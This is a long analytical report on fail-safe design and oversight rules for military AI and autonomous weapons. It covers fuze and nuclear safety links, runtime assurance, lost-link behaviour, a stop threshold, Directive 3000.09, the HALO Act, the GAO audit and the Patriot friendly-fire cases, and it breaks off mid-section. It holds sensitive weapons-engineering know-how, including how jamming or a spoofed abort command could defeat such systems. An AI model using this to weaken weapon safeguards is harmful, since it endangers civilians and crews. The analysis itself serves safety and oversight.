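A fuze sets off a warhead, and it must not do so in a warehouse or beside the crew that fires it. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) reports that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent physical signs of launch. An artillery fuze might need both the hard acceleration of firing and the spin of the shell, because dropping a crate can jolt the fuze but is unlikely to spin it as well.

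The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, limits the chance of arming before launch to one in a million. Two independent safety features can meet this limit if accidents defeat each of them once in 1,000 cases. The limit is one in 10,000 between launch and the munition leaving the launch tube, and one in 1,000 from then until it reaches a safe distance.

Safety features need more than separate wiring to be independent. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* rejects a design in which the munition's guidance processor reports that it has sensed launch acceleration, because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. A fault in the processor could produce the same report while the munition is stationary.

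Redington also describes a useful way to handle software in a fault tree. Engineers assume the software always fails, then check whether the remaining barriers are good enough. With the earlier figures for the armed aircraft, a recogniser that always gave the wrong label would cause a wrongful launch in about one encounter in 67, far too often for a force that will accept one in 10,000. Fuzes can pass this test because their mechanical barriers are so reliable, but those barriers establish only that a launch has happened, so the fuze will arm even if the weapon is heading for a bus.

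### Strong and weak links in nuclear weapons

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it, one with its parachute open. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that an accident like this can resemble a real attack, so sensing a fall is not enough to tell the two apart. Earlier designers had assumed that soldered joints would open in an accident, or that a short circuit would make the bomb a dud. Tests later showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably in accident conditions.

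Sandia National Laboratories responded with two kinds of component. A strong link is a tough switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear detonation. It stays locked until it receives a unique signal, a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part essential to detonation that stops working permanently under accident conditions such as intense heat. In a fire, the weak link has to fail before the strong link does, so that the weapon can't detonate if energy eventually leaks past the strong link.

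The American requirements limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in each credible accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it. No practical number of tests could show that a weapon meets the limit in every accident, so designers rely on basic physical properties such as melting temperature. Donnell counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. The accidents Donnell describes date from the 1960s, when designers were only beginning to make these changes, so the record is weak evidence for the later design.

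This approach is attractive for AI systems because the weapon becomes safe even in an accident nobody foresaw. The armed aircraft could require a distinctive code for approval instead of a simple voltage, and its missile could have a part that melts in an engine fire and disables it. Neither measure would stop an operator from approving an attack on a mislabelled bus, because the aircraft would receive a genuine code. Permanently disabling a weapon is also a poor response when the crew may need it a minute later.

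### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a complex controller normally runs the system while a safety monitor checks whether the system is about to leave its limits. If it is, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. This arrangement lets a force use software that nobody can fully verify, as long as the monitor, the switch and the simple controller all work. The 2021 guide gives the civilian standard ASTM F3269-17 as an example of runtime assurance.

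The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the armed aircraft flies at 100 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and the simple controller can bank it at 45 degrees. At that angle, the radius of the turn is the speed squared divided by gravity, or about 1,020 metres. A two-second delay adds 200 metres and a possible position error adds 50, so the controller has to take over at least 1,270 metres from the edge.

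If jamming raises the possible position error to 500 metres, the margin grows to 1,720 metres. In a permitted area three kilometres across, the margins from opposite sides would overlap, so the aircraft could not enter without triggering a recovery. The designers would have to fit better navigation, make the aircraft fly more slowly or choose a larger area.

Runtime assurance suits flying much better than target recognition, because a short program can turn an aircraft around but can't distinguish a launcher from a bus if the recogniser fails. The recogniser's monitor can only block the attack or call for human help, and it misses some errors.

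### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The American Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

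According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16's computer profiles the highest ground ahead and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. If that path would hit the ground, the computer starts the recovery. Asia Times reports that the computer returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude, and Defence Blog adds that the pilot can override it.

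In US Air Force tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/*N* rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.2 percent in similar conditions. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020. In two of that year's saves, the pilot had lost consciousness. Popular Science reports that the system took over at about 2,600 feet in one and 4,000 feet in the other, and that both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it.

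Sources disagree on the exact number of saves. In Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one of them definite. A count of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the saves are good evidence that a simple controller can take over from a person who has stopped responding.

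Use of the system is still spreading. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported in December 2026 that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to protect its F-16s in this way.

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy problem in one respect, because climbing is nearly always safer than hitting a mountain, and the mountain is stationary and not camouflaged. But it depends on satellite navigation and a stored terrain map, so jamming or a map error could make it less reliable.

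### When switching off can kill the crew

A ship's missile defence is much harder to make safe. A missile that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 90 seconds. If the software that classifies incoming objects develops a fault, the crew may die if the ship locks its weapons, but the ship may shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft if it keeps firing.

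The better approach is to let the classifier fail safe and make the defence fail-operational. When the classifier fails, the ship discards its output and continues with a simpler rule, such as engaging only objects that fly below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and straight at the ship. This rule would spare an airliner at cruising height, but the ship could still hit a friendly jet flying low or miss a missile diving from above. The reduced defence therefore needs its own tests and perhaps its own limits on where the crew can use it.

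A second independent sensor and weapon would help too. If each of two defences is out of action 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are out at once only 0.01 percent of the time. Identical software in both would undo much of this benefit. If two different programs disagree, the crew can't tell which one is wrong, but a third program allows a vote.

The 2021 guide supports continued operation in such cases. The Department of Defense recommends that an unmanned system under hostile fire put the defence of personnel first, even at the risk of catastrophic damage to itself. Sacrificing the machine to protect people is reasonable, but the recommendation doesn't address how much danger to an airliner is justified to protect the crew.

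### A rule for stopping

A simple calculation makes this tradeoff clearer. Let *p* be the probability that an attack would be wrong, given everything known at the time. Let *S* be the cost of stopping an attack that would have been right, and *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong one. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pW*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. Stopping is better when

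*pW* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* > *S* / (*S* + *W*).

If stopping does 1 unit of harm and a wrong attack does 99, the threshold is 1 percent. If both do equal harm, it is 50 percent. For the armed aircraft near the town, a wrong attack could kill a busload of people while stopping might let one vehicle escape, so the threshold should be low. For the ship, if holding fire against a real missile would lead to 100 deaths on average and shooting down an airliner would lead to 300, the threshold is 25 percent.

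The probability that a flagged object is a missile depends heavily on how common missiles are. Suppose the classifier flags 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other objects. In peacetime, if one object in 100,000 is a missile, about 99 percent of its alarms are false, and the ship should hold fire unless other evidence supports the alarm. In a battle where one object in ten is a missile, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are false, and the ship should fire. The crew can't just compare the classifier's confidence score with the threshold, because the same score can correspond to very different probabilities.

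Stopping loses less if the force can try again. At sea, if there is a 90 percent chance of finding the warship again tomorrow, the loss from stopping falls to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and a threshold of 1 percent falls to about 0.1 percent. Waiting for one more radar sweep can also be better than firing or giving up, but the ship has only 90 seconds to wait.

Nobody can measure the harm of a wrong attack or a missed one, but any threshold for stopping implies a comparison between them. A commander who stops only when the chance of error exceeds 20 percent treats a wrong attack as four times as bad as a missed one, and other people can then challenge that judgement. The rule can't justify an attack that the law requires a commander to call off.

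### When the link drops

A lost link is easy to detect, but designers still have to decide how long the aircraft should wait before acting. The 2021 guide recommends entering a safe state after a preset time without contact, and recommends that the system distinguish an unexpected loss from a planned one, such as radio silence.

One time limit for a lost link is seldom right for every component. Suppose the aircraft's link drops 20 times an hour for an average of five seconds, with exponentially distributed durations. If the aircraft went home after ten seconds without contact, it would abandon its search about 2.7 times an hour. If it waited 30 seconds, it would do so about once in 20 hours. The weapon should not wait that long, so the aircraft can lock it and delete any stored approval at once, circle for 30 seconds, and then go home if the link is still down.

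In the guide's examples of what happens without such planning, an aircraft with no return point in its software keeps flying until it is out of range, and a ground vehicle rolls down a slope into people or other vehicles. Operators should be able to set alternative recovery points, because a mission may take the aircraft too far from its original recovery point to return there.

Designers also have to decide in advance what a system will do when contact returns. In another of the guide's examples, an aircraft loses its link just after receiving an order to fire, with its weapons already powered. Its weapons should stay locked until the operator has seen a new picture and sent a new approval.

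The Department of Defense recommends that a weapon without communications not choose new targets, and that approvals of earlier targets expire after a time that suits the mission. The weapon could therefore still attack a previously approved target while the link is down. On an empty sea, it might be defensible to keep the approval for a short time if the target is a warship that the operator has just identified. Near a town, the approval should expire as soon as the link is lost.

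### When the enemy wants the system to stop

An enemy who knows the aircraft goes home after 30 seconds without contact can defeat the mission with a jammer. If the aircraft always takes the same route home, the enemy can also wait along it. False navigation signals could lead the aircraft somewhere else, which could make "return" the most dangerous choice. Fornoff lists jamming, enemy takeover and loss of the vehicle to the enemy among the usual safety concerns for unmanned systems.

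One response is to separate tasks that need permission from tasks that don't, so that jamming delays the attack without ending the mission. The aircraft can lock its weapon and still search, record pictures or move to a place with better reception. It can navigate by inertial sensors, which measure its own motion and need no outside signal, although their error grows with time. It can also choose among several return routes and keep trying different radio channels.

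The abort command needs protection too, because an enemy who can send it could easily use it against every aircraft in the force. But a long authentication procedure could make a genuine abort arrive too late. Since a false order to fire can kill people and a false abort usually just ends a mission, designers can reasonably make aborting quicker than firing, as long as both commands are hard to forge.

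An enemy could use jamming to force the ship's defence to shut down, and a missile might follow within seconds, which is a strong reason to keep a reduced defence running. The armed aircraft has no crew on board to protect, so its designers can accept more lost missions rather than let it attack without an operator or a reliable position.

### Safe states for the armed aircraft

The table gives one workable set of choices, assuming that the designers add inertial navigation and a second switch that can isolate the missile.

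| Failure | Warship on open sea | Vehicle near a town, with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Camera freezes or goes dark | Lock the weapon and return. | Lock the weapon, leave the town by inertial navigation and return. |
| Monitor rejects the recogniser's label | Hold fire and keep tracking while the operator compares the picture with radar or shipping reports. | Hold fire. Do not attack unless the operator has a live, wide view and time to judge it. |
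| Radio link drops | Lock the weapon and delete the approval at once. Circle for 30 seconds, then return. | Lock the weapon and delete the approval at once. Move to a preset point away from homes, then return if contact does not resume. |
| Operator is overloaded or does not answer | Let the proposal lapse and transfer the aircraft to another operator. | Let the proposal lapse. Attempt a transfer only after leaving the town. |
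| Limit check loses its position | Hold fire and keep searching until the position is reliable again. | Treat the position as "outside", lock the weapon and leave by inertial navigation. |
| Release switch fails a self-test | Isolate the missile with the second switch and land away from people. | Do the same, on a route that avoids homes. |
| Approval memory gives inconsistent readings | Delete the approval and ask for a new one. | Delete the approval, lock the weapon and leave. |

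A switch that closes by itself does not appear in the table because nothing can make the aircraft safe once the missile has launched. The designers have to prevent that failure, for example by keeping power disconnected from the missile until shortly before an attack.

These choices also create new consequential components. The aircraft now depends on the inertial sensors to leave the town, on a clock to measure the length of a dropout, and on the second switch to isolate a faulty missile. Each needs the same grading and hazard analysis as the original parts. If the inertial sensors can drift by a kilometre before the aircraft clears the houses, "leave the town" is not a safe state, and the designers have to improve the sensors or keep the aircraft away from towns.

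## Who decides, and what the rules require

Designers may conclude that the armed aircraft should stay away from towns, but they don't decide where it flies. That decision involves a programme manager, a safety review board, the official who accepts the remaining risk and, in the end, a commander.

### From the designer to the commander

The designers know best how the parts fail together. They can refuse to claim what the evidence doesn't support, for example that the operator is an independent safeguard while the link is jammed. But they can't stop the programme, and later readers may see their finding only as a single row in a long table.

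The programme manager sees the findings alongside the budget and schedule, and can send the design back or pay for more analysis. The manager also has to deliver the aircraft on time, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the work, as the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board does in the US Navy. Its members can ask for more tests or withhold their agreement, but someone outside the board accepts the risk.

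Under long-standing Department of Defense rules, the level of risk determines who can accept it. The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the future users has to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

The software grade therefore affects who must accept the risk. Suppose the developers can't finish the required analysis of the recogniser, which is likely for a learned model. At an index of 1, they record a high risk, which the top acquisition official has to accept. If the designers read the control category generously and count a hurried operator as an independent safeguard, the index becomes 2, the recorded risk is only serious, and a less senior official with less authority to refuse can accept it.

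The official can also accept the risk for a limited use, such as attacks on the open sea. This is safer than a general acceptance, which a commander could mistake for permission to use the aircraft anywhere.

The commander knows things that nobody knew during development, such as how many people live near the target and what will happen if it escapes. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires the heads of the major commands to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and operator training. In practice, a commander can narrow the approved use but not widen it.

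| Person | Knows best | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the parts fail together | To claim a safeguard that the tests don't support |
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and unfinished work | A design that needs more work |
| Review board | How other weapons have gone wrong | Its agreement |
| Accepting official | How the risk compares with the military need | The risk, or any use outside stated limits |
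| Commander | The place, the enemy and the cost of waiting | To send the aircraft |
| Operator | The live picture, if there is one | A particular attack |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the design

The directive requires minimising the probability and consequences of failures, which means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels. It gives no figure for "acceptable", so the force that will use the aircraft has to set a target, such as one wrongful launch in 10,000 encounters.

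The most specific design rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the enemy is jamming the link, the aircraft can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

The armed aircraft's geographic limit check covers the area but not the time period. A missile launched on a ten-minute-old approval would probably break the rule, because the operator believed the attack was no longer going ahead. But the directive doesn't specify how long an approval may last, so designers have to ask the operators and make their answer a requirement, such as a ten-second limit.

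The directive also requires that trained operators be able to see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, get feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An aircraft that held an approval without showing it on the operator's screen would fail the feedback requirement.

Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour, and their tests have to include an adversary who takes realistic countermeasures. After initial operational testing, further software changes need tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Before an autonomous weapon that requires senior approval enters service, its developers have to show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements can conflict for a learned model, because each retraining requires a full retest, which takes time.

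The directive sets requirements for testing AI but leaves the methods and pass marks to other officials. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

The directive lists features that every weapon needs, including the operator's interface, protection against tampering, cybersecurity and system safety under MIL-STD-882E. It does not list the components that must fail safe, so a designer still needs the hazard analysis to find parts such as the approval memory.

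### Which weapons need senior approval

American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before it enters service, and any one of them can block it by refusing. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

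Some weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction on targets
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

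The ship's missile defence would normally fall into the second group. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases. The exemptions and the waiver remove only that review, so the design rules still apply.

The armed aircraft is exempt because the operator selects every target. A unit frustrated by jamming might want to let it attack without an operator, but that would make the aircraft autonomous, and the commander would first need senior approval or a waiver. The same would be true if the operator could approve "any launcher of this model", because the directive doesn't count a type of target as a specific group of targets. This approval requirement is valuable because removing the operator more than tripled the risk of a wrongful launch in the fault tree.

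The rules provide less protection when the aircraft moves from the sea to a town. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The semi-autonomous aircraft never had a senior review, so the move would not trigger a new one. The service that owns it must still watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing, but this safeguard depends on someone noticing the change.

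Software that only supports decisions may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. A planning tool that ranks targets could therefore be exempt from these rules, even if its omissions lead to deaths. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, argues for treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change is sensible if the definition covers tools whose errors would alter an attack and excludes the many others.

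It's hard for outsiders to judge how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, so the public can't tell from such statements how often officials refuse approval.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year.

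The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. No updated text appears to have been made public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, in which case outsiders can't tell what changed. For now, the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules.

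The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "robustness" includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for an image recogniser, as the runway detector's results on blurred and noisy pictures suggest. The memorandum states these aims but has no rule about attack limits or lost links, so it leaves the design to others.

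The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help designers directly, because a supplier that updated the recogniser without notice could invalidate months of testing, and one that switched it off could end a mission. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. If those methods include pass marks for particular tasks, they may affect designers more than a revised directive does.

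### British and international rules

Britain's JSP 936 is binding within the Ministry of Defence, and its test is whether an AI system is dependable for a particular task and setting. This test catches the move from sea to town better than the American directive does, because it doesn't depend on whether the aircraft counts as autonomous. JSP 936 also makes named people responsible for the risk. The ministry has appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose latest annual report is *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025). But JSP 936 is mainly about process and responsibility, and does not require a release switch or a limit check to fail safe.

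The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", which include more than weapons. A tool that ranks targets could therefore qualify, even if Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it. The declaration also calls for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

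The "high-consequence" category is useful because it depends on what the AI is used for, so the same language model could be high-consequence in one task and not in another. However, the declaration doesn't define the term, so each state can decide which uses qualify.

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international panel that the Dutch government set up, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report offers strategic guidance, mostly to governments. It supports considering safety and responsibility from the start of design, but an engineer would still have to work out which parts of a system this affects.

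### The HALO Act

In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and make parts of it stricter.

Under the directive, a weapon that can't stay within its limits may ask the operator for input and then continue. The HALO Act would require the weapon to stop the attack until the operator and a commander had assessed what was wrong and recommended changes. That requirement would suit the armed aircraft near a town, but it could be fatal for the ship, which has 90 seconds to stop a missile. The bill exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, but not from this design requirement. The ship's designers would have to include its simpler backup rule in the limits they set beforehand, so that switching to the backup did not count as going outside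 those limits.

The bill would also bar a weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and attacking new targets while its communications link is degraded or lost. The Pentagon's 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on such platforms, but the 2023 version does not. The 2021 safety guide recommends the same behaviour, which the bill would make compulsory.

This rule still allows an attack on a target that an operator selected before the link failed, so it would not by itself prevent a launch based on a ten-minute-old approval. The bill's rule on time limits might prevent one, if the designers set a short enough limit. The bill also does not define "degraded", so the people running a programme could argue that a link with a three-second delay is not degraded.

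A previously approved weapon would need a new review before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures materially changed. The directive lists the same changes but requires a new review only if they are substantial enough to take the weapon outside its earlier approval.

The bill's exemptions from review are also close to the directive's, but differ in two important ways. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if nobody intends it to operate autonomously in any mode, whereas the bill exempts it only if it is incapable of doing so. If an operator could let the armed aircraft attack without approval by changing one software setting, the aircraft would need a review under the bill but might not under the directive. The bill would also remove the exemption for weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms if the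 area they fire into includes dense housing or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that these weapons can distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings.

However, the bill's main definition is confusing. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The armed aircraft might qualify because its recogniser identifies targets by itself. But the bill also lists identifying potential targets as something a semi-autonomous weapon can do. If Congress uses the bill's language, it should clarify the definition first, because the review requirement depends on it.

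By the summer, Congress was moving a different proposal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Schiff's was one of several separate proposals. The committee's version would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, records of how the system selected targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. It would also require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", a narrow use of "fail-safe". Operators can't take manual control of an aircraft whose link has failed, so designers would still have to choose a safe state for it. In July, the committee's text was still a draft and the HALO Act was still a bill.

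| Document | Force | Most specific demands on a design |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | Binding inside the department | End an attack or ask the operator when it leaves its limits; show the system's status |
| White House memorandum | Binding on national security agencies | Prevent suppliers from disabling the AI or changing it without approval |
| JSP 936 | Binding inside the British ministry | Show that the system is dependable in its intended setting |
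| Political declaration | Voluntary | Be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| GC REAIM report | Advice | None for particular parts |
| U.S. Senate HALO bill | Proposed in June 2026 | Attack no new targets after losing the link; report the quality of input data |

None of these documents ranks components by how much harm their failure could do. The directive and the HALO Act come closest, because they specify how a weapon must behave in particular situations, and engineers can work out which parts that behaviour depends on. For example, a rule against selecting new targets without a communications link depends on the radio, the clock that times a dropout and the memory that stores the targets already selected.

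### What the GAO survey found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The programme covers much more than weapons. It puts the department's ethical principles for AI into practice through six general commitments, or tenets, which include oversight, testing and real-time monitoring.

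GAO surveyed ten officials, each about one project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon’s guidelines for "responsible AI" aren’t always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six officials had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.
- Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
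- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

The third result is the most worrying for fail-safe design because choosing a safe state and deciding to repeat an analysis both depend on somebody noticing that a model has got worse or that its surroundings have changed. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon passes its senior review, but it isn't clear how many of the three projects were autonomous weapons.

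The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. GAO asked about ten of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported in February 2026, or fewer than 3 percent. GAO selected the ten itself, and even in a random sample of that size, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. An official's "don't know" also doesn't prove that nobody has planned any monitoring. The tenets themselves come from a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a formal department instruction.

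GAO's findings about staff are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. The Pentagon authorised ten positions for its Responsible AI work in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026 and did not expect to fill more. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit, the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had in that period.

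GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October.

### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritises speed. According to GAO's summary, the strategy set new timelines for AI development, called for an "AI first" force and directed the department to measure how new AI affects missions. It also redefined responsible AI to include using models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military uses.

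Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the main reason in a speech that month, quoted by NPR. He objected to staff and committee work that takes months or years, and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". NSPM-11 adds that rivals are deploying their own military AI with little regard for human oversight.

Defence against drones is probably the best case for this view. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth's guidance, which the department reissued in corrected form in November, was meant to speed up approval of weapons that can destroy drones. Soldiers may die waiting for such a weapon, and a weapon that shoots down a small drone over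 an empty field is unlikely to kill a civilian.

Critics reply that careful work can make adoption faster. GAO argues that the Pentagon has to develop AI responsibly so that troops can use it "quickly and confidently". This view draws support from Kane and Chaudhry's warning that operators bypass a model when nobody has established how it fails. Critics in Congress want firmer rules, but the office that would check weapons against those rules may be short of money. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent operational testing office by two thirds.

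The disagreement is partly about numbers that neither side provides. Suppose a review of the armed aircraft takes three months, and having the aircraft in service would save two soldiers a month, so six soldiers would die because of the wait. If the review has a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, it saves ten lives on average, and the force should wait. At 5 percent, it saves only five, and the force should not wait. These figures are invented, but they show why the truth of Hegseth's claim depends on the system. It is much more plausible for a counter-drone gun at a remote base than for an armed aircraft near a town.

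The calculation also gives harm to soldiers and harm to residents equal weight. Soldiers suffer most of the harm from waiting, but much of the harm from a hidden fault falls on residents, who have no say in how much risk to accept. A commander may have good reasons to give the soldiers' lives extra weight, but should say so openly when accepting the risk.

The force often has a third choice, which is to use the aircraft at sea while testers finish evaluating it for use over the town. This gives commanders a useful aircraft right away and provides records from real flights.

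Hegseth's complaint about committees is also stronger than the case against testing. A council that doesn't meet for months delays the people who need its advice, and three specialists can't promptly help with 378 uses of AI, even if the services do most of the work themselves. Filling the other seven positions would be a cheap first step for the Pentagon toward faster decisions without more hidden faults.

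## What accidents and trials show about the parts that mattered

Past accidents offer a rough test of whether a failure table, a fault tree or a search for unsafe commands would have led designers to the right component in time. The Patriot missile system, the Aegis combat system and the Cold War warning systems were automated, but they followed rules written by people and did not use machine learning, so they are better evidence about displays, operating modes, radios and crews than about learned models.

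### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In March 2003, US Army Patriot batteries in Kuwait were protecting ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March, one battery tracked a British Tornado returning from Iraq and descending towards its base. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

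The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF.

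US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the crew had followed the rules. Designers who relied only on this explanation would repair the IFF and leave the computer's criteria unchanged.

A fault tree could have shown how little protection remained. A battery would normally have three ways to learn that an aircraft was friendly: an encrypted reply, an unencrypted reply and information from headquarters. If, for illustration, each failed independently once in 100 cases, all three would fail together once in a million. This battery had only the encrypted reply, so it would fail to identify one friendly aircraft in 100. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, also identifies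 the reliance on a single source as a central weakness.

McCarthy treats the unencrypted codes as a double-check that was missing. They might not have saved this Tornado, because a power failure on the aircraft could have stopped both encrypted and unencrypted replies. The data link to headquarters was probably the more valuable safeguard, since it could provide information that did not depend on the Tornado's equipment.

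The crew could have taken the safer option of waiting. British investigators concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew, who had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The better time to prevent the accident was before the battery began operating, when commanders could have narrowed the criteria to weapons that Iraq was known to have. They could also have barred a battery without a data link from firing in self-defence on the computer's classification alone.

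Rare errors were much more likely to kill somebody because Patriot batteries had so many chances to fire wrongly on friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, it estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If batteries wrongly fired once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two shootdowns, which is how many occurred.

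Patriot also performed its main mission well. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Analysts who considered only that mission would have found little to fix.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this arrangement failed.

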